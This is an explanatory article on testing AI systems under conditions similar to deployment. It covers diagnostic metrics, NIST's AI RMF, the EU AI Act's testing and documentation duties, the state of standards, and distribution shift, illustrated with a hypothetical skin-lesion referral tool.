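# Testing AI systems under conditions similar to deployment

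## Intended purpose, conditions of use and the basic measures

Testing an AI system under conditions similar to deployment means measuring how well it works with the people, inputs, equipment and routines involved in its use after release. Developers usually start with an easier test, training the system on most of a data set and testing it on the rest. This measures how well the system performs on more data of the same kind, but not how well it will perform in a hospital, bank or school whose data look different.

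Testing before release has to support the claim that a stated system, used for a stated purpose under stated conditions, performs well enough. The claim covers a particular version of the system. In draft guidance of January 2025 on medical devices that contain AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted manufacturers to record which version of a model they tested and how it differs from the one they release, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports. The *intended purpose* is the use that the provider specifies. The *provider* is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The *deployer* is the organisation or person that then uses it. The *conditions of use* are the people, inputs, equipment, setting and workflow that the system will meet. Judging whether the system performs well enough requires a *metric*, which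 is a defined quantity such as the share of diseased patients the system finds, and a value that the metric must reach. If the provider changes the system, purpose, conditions of use, metric or required value, the existing evidence supports a different claim from the one the provider now makes.

### An invented example: flagging skin lesions for referral

Suppose a company trains a model on photographs from dermatology clinics. Trained staff took the photographs in good light with clinic cameras, and another doctor had already referred each patient because of a worrying lesion. The company wants to sell the tool to general practices. A general practitioner (GP) or nurse will photograph a mole or other lesion with whatever camera the practice owns. The tool will flag the picture for referral to a dermatologist or leave it unflagged, and the GP will decide what to do. The company is the provider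 and the practices are the deployers. The company and the tool are hypothetical, and any figures given for them are made up.

The provider's images and the intended use involve different kinds of patients, photographers and cameras. These differences are reason enough for caution. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* notes that accuracy on curated specialist images often fails to carry over to smartphones and primary care.

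The stated conditions of use for a real product can be narrow. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, an observational study of 1,230 lesions at a dermatology department in North West England, used an algorithm named DERM. Patients were ineligible if they were under 18 or had four or more lesions. Lesions were ineligible if they were over 2.3 cm, ulcerated, previously biopsied, under hair, tattoos or scars, or on the genitals, palms or soles. Good results on eligible lesions are no evidence about DERM's performance on ineligible ones, so clinic staff have to recognise these exclusions and apply them.

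DERM was also used at a different point in patients' care, after a GP had referred them. In interviews for *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, patients, clinicians and AI researchers discussed using AI at several points: by patients themselves before they see a clinician, alongside the clinician, or afterwards to sort referrals. One patient thought a tool at home would at least be better than searching the web, while another doubted that patients had the training to use one. The same model would have a different intended purpose at each point, and would need a separate test for each.

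### Verification, validation and the whole system

In engineering, *verification* confirms, with objective evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements, while *validation* confirms that it meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". NIST's *verification* and NIST's *validation*, two glossary pages of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, take these definitions from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management. Engineers also say, more briefly, that verification is about building the system right and validation is about building the right system. This version appears in SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)* and SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, part of an online handbook of systems engineering. One of the handbook's definitions of validation also covers conditions of use, by requiring that the system achieve its use "in the intended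 operational environment".

The specification of the lesion tool might require it to accept photographs above a certain resolution, answer within five seconds and write the answer into the patient's record. Engineers can verify all of that in an afternoon. But verification only checks the tool against its specification, which may be wrong. If nobody wrote down that photographs taken in GP practices are often blurred, for example, the tool could pass and still be useless to a GP.

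People who build AI models often use "validation" differently, to mean adjusting a model's settings during development against a "validation set" of data. The FDA acknowledged this usage in its draft, according to DLA Piper, but it uses the word in the engineers' sense. A developer who reports good "validation accuracy" has usually not validated the model in the engineers' sense.

The word "system" is also easy to misread as meaning only the model. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* explains for manufacturers how the FDA's draft distinguishes a model from a device. A model is a mathematical construct that produces a prediction from new input, and a device contains one or more models and puts them to an intended purpose. In the lesion example, the model turns a picture into a score. The system also includes the camera, the software that rejects blurred pictures, the wording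 on the screen, the GP who reads it and the practice's routine for sending referrals. Even if the model scores the picture correctly, a patient with melanoma can go home without a referral because the GP distrusts the flag or the nurse photographed the wrong mole.

Researchers tend to test the model alone. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, contrast the usual practice in machine learning, which compares models with one another, with the evaluation that a high-stakes application needs, where performance depends on the system around the model. The FDA's January 2025 draft of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* covers performance validation and usability in separate appendices. Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA's human factors expectations*, interpret the draft to mean that manufacturers should consider how people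 and AI work as a team. Tests of the model alone are still useful, although they cover only one component of the system. They are cheap, and a developer can run one on thousands of stored images overnight, which would be impossible in a test with working GPs.

### The basic measures, with a count of cases

Most measures in this field come from counting four kinds of result. *Study design*, a medical research article, gives an example in which researchers test a sample of 200 people, 40 of whom have a disease. The test is positive for 32 of the 40 (true positives) and negative for the other 8 (false negatives). Among the 160 people without the disease, it is wrongly positive for 40 (false positives) and correctly negative for 120 (true negatives).

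| Measure | Definition | In this sample |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of true cases among everyone tested | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| Accuracy | Share of all results that are correct | 152 of 200 = 76% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of true cases that the test flags | 32 of 40 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that the test leaves unflagged | 120 of 160 = 75% |
| Positive predictive value, or precision | Share of flagged people who are true cases | 32 of 72 = 44% |
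| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged people who are not cases | 120 of 128 = 94% |

Accuracy is the most familiar of these and the easiest to misread. A "test" that declared all 200 people healthy would be right 160 times, an accuracy of 80%, and so would beat the real test while finding nobody. The rarer the disease, the worse this gets. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a skin cancer app advertised with "99.8% accuracy" and point out that, across the general population, a program that never reported melanoma could score about as well. (The EU AI Act uses "accuracy" more broadly, for how well a system does its task.)

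Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately. A test report needs both, because a system that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. Many AI models produce a score, and the provider picks a cut-off above which the system flags a case. A lower cut-off catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, so a sensitivity figure applies only to a model at a particular cut-off. The choice of cut-off depends partly on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, as *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* explains. Testers can also apply both measures to the whole system, for example by counting how many patients with melanoma the GP refers after seeing the tool's answer.

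Positive predictive value is what a GP looking at a flag would want to know, and it moves with prevalence. Keep the sensitivity of 80% and the specificity of 75%, but give the test to 10,000 people of whom only 2% have the disease. It flags 160 of the 200 who are ill and 2,450 of the 9,800 who are healthy. Of 2,610 flagged people, 160 are ill, so the positive predictive value has dropped from 44% to about 6%. In general, with prevalence *p*:

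positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

A predictive value measured in a dermatology clinic, where another doctor has already picked out the suspicious lesions, is therefore of little use to a general practice. Sensitivity and specificity transfer better between settings, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes them as generally considered stable for a given test. But this holds only if the cases and pictures are alike in both places, and with the lesion tool they may well differ.

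All of these counts need a *reference standard*, the procedure that determines who really is a case. Textbook examples assume that it makes no mistakes. For skin lesions the usual reference is a biopsy, but doctors do not biopsy moles that look harmless, so those moles have no confirmed diagnosis. The provider of the lesion tool must also decide what counts as a case. Only cancers count if the purpose is to find cancer, but if it is to support referral, a benign lesion that any dermatologist would have wanted to see arguably counts too. The same flags would then give a different sensitivity.

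The last basic measure describes how far chance could have moved the others. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, would contain the true value about 95% of the time. For a proportion *s* observed in *n* cases, a common approximation is

*s* ± 1.96 × √[*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*]

For the 32 of 40 above, this gives a sensitivity between 68% and 92%. With 320 of 400, the estimate is still 80%, but the interval narrows to 76% to 84%. Here *n* is the number of people with the disease, since healthy people aren't used to estimate sensitivity. At a prevalence of 2%, testers would have to recruit about 2,000 people to get 40 cases. The formula is unreliable when the estimate is near 0% or 100%. For 40 out of 40, it gives an interval of zero width, whereas better methods put the lower end at about 91%.

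The interval around a score accounts only for chance. A very narrow interval from a test on 50,000 clinic photographs shows that the score is precise for clinic photographs, but not that it holds for photographs taken elsewhere. Similarly, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that if a sample under-represents a group of people, the score and its interval may both fail to hold for that group.

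### What NIST recommends

The US AI Risk Management Framework (NIST, 2023) is the best-known official statement of the idea that AI systems should be tested under conditions similar to deployment. It is a general guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI, and consists mostly of numbered outcomes under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under MAP 1.1, the organisation records the system's intended purposes, types of user and expected deployment settings. Two of the outcomes under Measure build on that record.

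Under MEASURE 2.3, organisations should measure performance or "assurance criteria" quantitatively or qualitatively, demonstrate them "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", and document the measures. Under MEASURE 2.5, they should show that the system is valid and reliable. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Organisations should also document how far the system's results generalise beyond the conditions in which they developed it. For the lesion tool, the provider might record under MEASURE 2.5 that all the training images came from clinics and that it has no evidence on children.

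NIST's companion Playbook suggests actions for each outcome. *Measure*, the part that covers these two, explains the reason for 2.3: tests confined to stored data and computer simulation only approximate real use, so they can only predict the system's effects. It therefore suggests that organisations measure the system before deployment in conditions similar to the expected ones, and regularly test it in "non-optimized conditions" together with specialists in how people use software. With the same specialists, they should look for features of the setting that they can turn into test scenarios. They should record false positive and false negative rates, judged against what is actually true in the place of use, along with practical matters such as response time, and the competence and experience of the people involved. They should also talk to the communities that the system may affect, and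 document the differences between the test setting and the deployment environment.

The Playbook's suggestions for 2.5 include defining the operating conditions for which the organisation will validate the system, reporting statistical uncertainty, checking that a stand-in measure tracks what it stands for, and logging the inputs whenever someone tries to use the system outside its range.

NIST does not define how closely test conditions must match deployment. It leaves the choice of metrics and exact threshold values to human judgement, so two providers could both say they had followed MEASURE 2.3 after tests of very different quality. The suggestion to document differences between test and deployment conditions may therefore be the most useful of the suggestions. No test setting matches the real one completely, but a GP practice that can read how they differ can judge whether the differences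 matter for its own patients.

NIST is revising its voluntary framework, according to the main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, and plans to update the Playbook afterwards. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The wording of 2.3 and 2.5 mentions none of those subjects and could stay unchanged, but the Playbook's advice under 2.3 to keep a "demographically diverse" team seems more likely to change. NIST is also preparing a draft standard on testing and evaluating AI, which so far exists only in outline. Ignoring this guidance breaks no law, whereas the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them.

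## What the EU AI Act requires providers to show

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is a general law on artificial intelligence that the European Union adopted in 2024. Its testing duties fall mainly on providers of *high-risk AI systems*. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess before sale under one of the laws listed in Annex I. The lesion tool would be high-risk as a medical device, since EU rules normally require an outside assessment of software that informs a diagnosis.

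These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Its 43 amendments to the 2024 Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), change parts of Article 10 but leave Articles 9, 13 and 15 and Annex IV unchanged.

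### The duty to test

Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management system throughout a product's life, and testing is part of it. Paragraphs 6 to 8 contain the main testing requirements (European Commission, *Article 9*).

Article 9(6) requires providers to test high-risk AI systems to find the most suitable measures against risk. Testing must also ensure that the systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose" and comply with the other high-risk requirements, including human oversight under Article 14. A provider who tests only the model's answers has therefore probably not done everything Article 9(6) requires.

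The Act doesn't define "consistently". It could mean that performance holds up over time, which is how Article 15 uses the word, or across the people, places and equipment covered by the intended purpose. Suppose the lesion tool finds 92% of melanomas overall, but 95% in pictures from most cameras and 70% in those from a cheaper camera that some practices own (invented figures). The average is respectable, but a practice with the cheaper camera would have little reason to call the tool consistent.

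Article 9(7) allows testing in real-world conditions, under the rules of Article 60, but does not require it. A provider may therefore test only on stored or staged cases, if those tests are enough to show what the other paragraphs require.

Article 9(8) requires providers to test at suitable points during development, and always before they place the system on the market or put it into service. Supplying a system to a deployer for first use counts as putting it into service, so a company can't leave the required testing to its first customers. The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". Because these must be defined beforehand, a provider can't run the test and then set the threshold to match the result. Article 9(8) does not specify where the provider must record the threshold, or whether a provider whose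 system fails the test may lower the threshold and try again.

### How deployment conditions come in

The expectation that tests should resemble use comes from reading Article 9(8) together with other provisions, mainly Articles 3(12), 9(6) and 10(4). Article 9(8) itself does not mention deployment conditions.

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose to include "the specific context and conditions of use" given in the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows this definition unchanged. Article 9(6) requires consistent performance for the intended purpose, and therefore under those conditions. Article 3(18) likewise defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. If a provider sells a tool to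 general practices, a score on clinic photographs does not by itself establish performance in this sense.

Article 10(3) also requires data sets for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the intended purpose. They must have suitable statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom deployers will use the system. Article 10(4) requires them to take account of features particular to the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, to the extent that the intended purpose requires it. For the lesion tool, that would mean test pictures that reflect the patients, cameras and photographers of general practice. These requirements also apply to test data for systems built without training on data.

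Measuring performance for particular groups can require sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient. Providers must protect the sensitive data and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

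Article 10(4) is the strongest support for this argument because it refers to the setting directly. The definition of intended purpose is weaker support because it draws on documents that the provider writes. A company whose tool fails on phone pictures can restrict the intended purpose to one approved camera and test only with that. This is legitimate, and often sensible, if practices can keep to the restriction. But sales material also counts, so advertising good results "with any smartphone" widens the purpose again, even if the instructions restrict it. Providers must also evaluate the risks of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely, such as a nurse using a phone when the approved camera has a flat battery.

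Article 10 concerns data sets, so a provider could satisfy Article 10(4) by running the model on thousands of pictures collected from general practices, without any GP using the system. Other provisions partly cover use. When providers choose risk measures, Article 9(5) requires them to consider the presumable context of use and the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer. Article 15(4) requires systems to be resilient to errors that arise from their interaction with people. Together these provisions make a good case for testing with users, but they don't explicitly require testing in a working practice, and Article 9(7) makes it hard to argue that such a duty exists.

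### Accuracy, robustness and the written record

Article 15(1) of the Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. Each must reach an "appropriate level", and the system must keep up that performance over its whole lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*).

The Act does not define "accuracy" or set a numerical level for it. When the Commission asked for standards on the subject, it used "accuracy" to mean a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and treated the share of correct answers as only one possible measure. Article 15(3) also refers to accuracy metrics in the plural. Sensitivity and specificity would both be accuracy metrics for the lesion tool, and the average error in days might be one for a system that estimates how long a machine part will last.

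Article 15(4), on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, which is stricter than requiring an appropriate level of resilience. Providers may use backup systems and plans for failing safely, among other means. The paragraph also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If the lesion tool learned from biopsy results, for example, it would seldom learn from the melanomas it had missed, because doctors rarely biopsy a mole that nobody has flagged.

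Article 15(5) requires the system to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the safeguards must cover corrupted training data, corrupted pre-trained components, inputs made to mislead the model and attacks that extract confidential information.

Several provisions require the provider to document test results. Under Article 15(3), the instructions for use must declare the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics. Under Article 13(3), they must also state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system and which deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give performance for specific groups of people and specifications for the input data. If the lesion tool does worse on blurred pictures,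 a GP should be able to learn this from the instructions before buying it.

The technical documentation under Annex IV goes further, although its readers are authorities and notified bodies rather than customers. It must describe the testing procedures, the test data and their main characteristics, and the metrics, and include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. "All" seems to include reports of failed tests, which makes it harder for a company to try ten test sets and present only the best result. The provider must also explain why its metrics suit the system, and give the expected accuracy both overall and for specific groups. Annex IV does not mention thresholds, which would have to appear in the detailed description of the risk management system that it also requires.

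Since the Digital Omnibus, small and medium-sized enterprises and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" may supply the Annex IV information in a simplified form that the Commission is to provide. The amendment does not lower the required performance.

### What counts as good enough

A provider can follow all of these requirements and still be unsure what test result it needs, because the two phrases that should specify it, "probabilistic thresholds" and "appropriate level", are ambiguous.

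The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", and the phrase has no settled meaning in statistics, so whether a tool passes can depend on how the phrase is read. Suppose the provider of the lesion tool requires a sensitivity of 90%, and the tool flags 184 of 200 melanomas in testing (all figures here are invented). On the plainest reading, the measured rate must reach the threshold, so the tool passes with 92%.

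A statistician might object that the word "probabilistic" would be redundant unless the provider had to take chance into account. On that reading, the tool fails, because the 95% confidence interval around 184 out of 200 runs from about 88% to 96%, so the provider cannot rule out a true sensitivity below 90%.

The threshold can also be read as a limit on how often harm may occur, since Article 9 is about risk management and Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If 50 in every 10,000 patients photographed have a melanoma, a tool that misses 8% of melanomas leaves about 4 patients in 10,000 with an unflagged cancer. The tool passes if that rate is within the provider's limit for missed cancers, so the result could change with prevalence even if sensitivity stayed the same.

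Engineers may instead take "threshold" to mean the model's cut-off. This reading fits the sentence worst, because Article 9(8) is about what a provider tests a system *against*, and a cut-off is a setting the provider tests it *at*.

The measured-rate reading is the most natural one, but a cautious provider does not have to rely on it. If the lower end of the confidence interval is above the required rate, the system also passes under the statistician's reading. The provider can then work out what the remaining errors mean for patients. The Act gives little guidance on how to choose the required rate.

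"Appropriate level" is harder to interpret because readings differ on what to compare the system with. Article 9(5) suggests a comparison with acceptable risk, since the risk that remains after the provider has taken its measures must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider makes that judgement first. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 74*, which reproduces the preamble passage on accuracy, suggests a comparison with other technology. It ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own. However, Article 8 also requires providers to take the state of the art into account.

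The two comparisons can give different results. If every tool on the market misses a third of melanomas, a new one that does the same is in line with the state of the art but may still be too dangerous to use. A tool with an acceptable level of risk may also lag well behind its competitors. *AI Risk Management* (2026), draft standard prEN 18228 from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, defines "state of the art" as what people in the field currently and generally accept as good practice. The term therefore doesn't mean the best result in the latest research paper. Because AI advances quickly, the difference between accepted practice and the best available system can be large.

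The open wording makes sense because the same articles apply to exam marking, border control and skin lesion assessment, and no single percentage or metric would suit them all. The right balance between misses and false alarms also differs between uses. A figure written into law in 2024 could be far too low by the time the duties apply. EU product law also normally leaves detail to standards. According to the European Ombudsman, legislation under the "New Approach" has set only essential requirements since 1985.

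One objection is that providers choose the thresholds their own systems must meet. Two companies could sell rival lesion tools for the same purpose, one tested against a sensitivity of 80% and the other against 95%, and each could argue that its threshold was appropriate. An authority that disagreed would have to challenge each product separately. How many missed cancers are tolerable is also partly a moral and political question, and the Act leaves it first to the company that profits from the sale.

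The Act is easier to criticise for leaving out rules on method than for leaving out numerical thresholds. Legislators could reasonably decline to set one required sensitivity for every medical AI tool. It is harder to see why the Act does not specify whether providers must account for chance in their test results, or whether they may revise a threshold after seeing those results, since the answers hardly depend on the product. Standards could settle both questions without setting numerical thresholds.

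### Who checks

Under the Act, a *conformity assessment* is the process of showing that a system meets the high-risk requirements. Who carries it out depends on the kind of system.

For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, providers assess their own compliance. They check their quality management system and technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking. No outsider has to examine the test results before the system goes on sale. The exception is biometric systems, whose providers may assess their own compliance only if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover the requirements. Otherwise they need a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments.

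Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, go through the assessment procedure in their own product law, which also covers the AI Act's requirements. The company behind the lesion tool would deal with one notified body for both laws. That body can ask for the test data and for further tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. A body that already assesses such products has until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

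Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, they may do so only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's high-risk requirements. Articles 9 to 15 now do not apply directly to AI in machinery, because the Digital Omnibus moved the machinery law to Section B of Annex I.

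After release, national *market surveillance authorities* supervise AI systems. They can demand the documentation and the training, validation and testing data. They can also order a provider to correct a system or take it off the market. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can ask the market surveillance authorities to organise a test of the system if the documents are not enough to establish whether a breach has occurred. The Commission's AI Office supervises instead when one company has built both a general-purpose model and the system based on it, with exceptions that include products under Annex I.

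A provider that fails to meet the high-risk requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For giving authorities incorrect or misleading information, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the Digital Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces a fine of at most €3 million for failing to meet the requirements, down from €15 million.

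For most Annex III systems, no one outside the provider may read a test report until something has gone wrong. The value of outside review depends largely on whether authorities ask for reports without waiting for a complaint, and whether they have staff who can tell a representative test set from one chosen for convenience.

### Standards and guidance so far

*Harmonised standards* are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into something engineers can follow. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write them and reviews the result. If it then cites a standard in the Official Journal, systems that meet that standard have a *presumption of conformity*. According to the Commission's standardisation request, the presumption applies to whichever requirements of Articles 9 to 15 the standard covers. Providers may prove compliance in another way.

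The standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The delay was one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards portal, shows the work under way in July. These are the standards that matter most for testing:

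| Standard | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Published; cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management, with a clause on testing | Draft of May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems | In development in July 2026 |
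| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent out for comment on 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | In development in July 2026 |

The only finished standard is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July as the first standard in support of the Act. It became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider organises its work, including its testing procedures, so a company could follow it fully and still not know whether a sensitivity of 85% is appropriate.

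The risk management draft comes closer. Its clause 8 covers testing, including the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. The draft defines a test plan as a written document in the provider's risk management file, so a provider who followed it would have a dated place to record thresholds. According to a note to its definition of performance, testers evaluate performance in the context of use. This supports the reading of Article 9(8) above. The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If it becomes a harmonised standard in this form, providers will have to write down their limits but will still choose them themselves. The German public consultation on the draft closed on 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), and the wording may still change.

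Work on the accuracy and robustness standards has barely started. DIN, the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the accuracy part on its project page *AI trustworthiness framework*, and it gives the same date for robustness. That leaves about sixteen months before the duties begin for Annex III systems, which is little time given how far earlier standards work has overrun. Who writes the standards will matter if they end up deciding what counts as accurate enough, but the process has been criticized for its secrecy. In November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

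The Digital Omnibus added another way to show compliance with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A high-risk system counts as meeting them if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. This route doesn't cover the requirements for accuracy or robustness. The lesion tool couldn't use it, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

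The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. In May 2026 it published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements themselves, but these do not appear to have come out by early December 2026. Article 15(2) also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, but it sets no deadline and does not require providers to use them.

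The Digital Omnibus lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 for medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I where sector-specific law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027, so the company behind the lesion tool may learn only a year before its deadline which of these requirements it must meet under the AI Act. If it sells the tool before 2 August 2028 and does not significantly change the design afterwards, the high-risk requirements may never apply to the tool. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

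## Why laboratory performance may not hold in use

The AI Act calls for a system to perform well under its conditions of use, but developers usually measure performance in more convenient settings. The score is an average over test cases, so whether it holds after release depends on which cases they included.

### What a test score estimates

Let *x* be an input such as a photograph, *y* its correct answer and *f* a model. A loss ℓ gives the cost of each answer, in the simplest version 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A *distribution* P specifies how often each possible case turns up. The model's expected error is an average in which each case counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

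R(*f*, P) = Σ P(*x*, *y*) × ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)

Testers cannot measure the loss on every possible case, so they estimate R(*f*, P) by averaging the losses on a sample from P. But general practice has a different distribution, Q, so testing only on clinic photographs, however many, does not directly measure R(*f*, Q).

Theory offers a limit on how far apart the two can be. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give it in this form:

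|accuracy on P − accuracy on Q| ≤ *d*(P, Q)

Here *d* is a distance between the two distributions, such as the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of cases under each. If a program could always tell clinic photographs from GPs' photographs, this distance would be 1, and the limit would allow any accuracy in general practice.

Data from real use may also not represent the conditions a tester wants to study. In California, companies testing automated cars had to report disengagements, which are occasions when automated driving stopped and a person took over. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that each company could choose its own vehicles and routes, so a low disengagement rate may reflect a good system or easy roads.

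A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it meets in use. To see what can shift, it helps to split the probability of a case in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

P(*y*) is the prevalence, and P(*x* | *y*) describes what true cases and non-cases look like. P(*x*) is the mix of inputs, and P(*y* | *x*) is the chance that each answer is correct for a given input. Any of these may differ between testing and deployment, and may keep changing after release.

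### When true cases become rarer

If only the prevalence changes, sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the lesion tool has 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity in both settings. These figures and the two prevalences below are invented.

| Per 1,000 photographs | Clinic data, 30% prevalence | General practice, 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 285 of 300 | 19 of 20 |
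| Non-cases flagged | 105 of 700 | 147 of 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 73% | 11% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 85% |
| Accuracy of never flagging anything | 70% | 98% |

The tool is as good as before at telling lesions apart, but a GP would see nearly eight false alarms for every correct flag. Accuracy barely changes. With prevalence *p*, it equals *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity, so here it must stay between 85% and 95%, even when most flags are false. In general practice, a tool that never flagged anything would be 13 percentage points more accurate.

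*Predictive model for daily risk alerts in sepsis patients in the ICU* describes a model that predicts whether intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will survive. It reports two external validations, meaning tests on data from outside the setting where the developers built the model. At a large hospital, the model was right for about 82% of 417 patients, but 350 of them survived, so predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 84%. On an American database where more than half the patients died, the model's accuracy was lower, at 77%, but predicting death for everyone would have been right for only 58%.

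The two results were in the opposite order on a measure called the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which was 0.73 at the hospital and 0.84 on the database. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Neither prevalence alone nor the choice of cut-off changes it.

A change in prevalence is the easiest shift to spot, because testers can compare the share of true cases in the test set with audits or disease registers from the place of use. If diagnoses there take months, the share of inputs the system flags gives an early hint. The lesion tool, for example, would flag 39% of the clinic photographs and 17% of those from general practice. Many test sets include extra true cases on purpose, because a sample at 2% prevalence contains so few. This is a sensible way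 to estimate sensitivity, provided the tester recalculates the predictive values for the real prevalence.

The recalculation assumes that nothing else has changed, which is often false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a sepsis warning model on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of stays by patients under 34 and in 7% of stays by those over 69. If the model's overall sensitivity of 62% and specificity of 88% had applied to both groups, the share of alerts that were correct would have risen from about 3% in the younger group to 27% in the older group. Instead it fell from 23% to 14%, because specificity was 99% in the younger group and only 68% in the older group. Older patients are often ill in ways that resemble sepsis. The recalculation gives a useful first estimate,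 but a provider still has to test each important group.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs P(*x*) changes between training and use, while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a hospital may stain its tissue samples differently from the hospitals that supplied the training data, or a clinic may use a different camera. A model that had learned the true relation between images and diagnoses would remain accurate, but real models learn it only approximately, and mainly for the kinds of input they were trained on.

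Small changes to prompts can greatly reduce a language model's accuracy. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) compares accuracy before and after various prompt changes. Rephrasing the prompt templates lowered accuracy from 98% to 71% on one task. Typing errors lowered it from 96% to 80% on another, while longer prompts lowered it by only one percentage point on a third. These differences would have been hard to guess without running the test.

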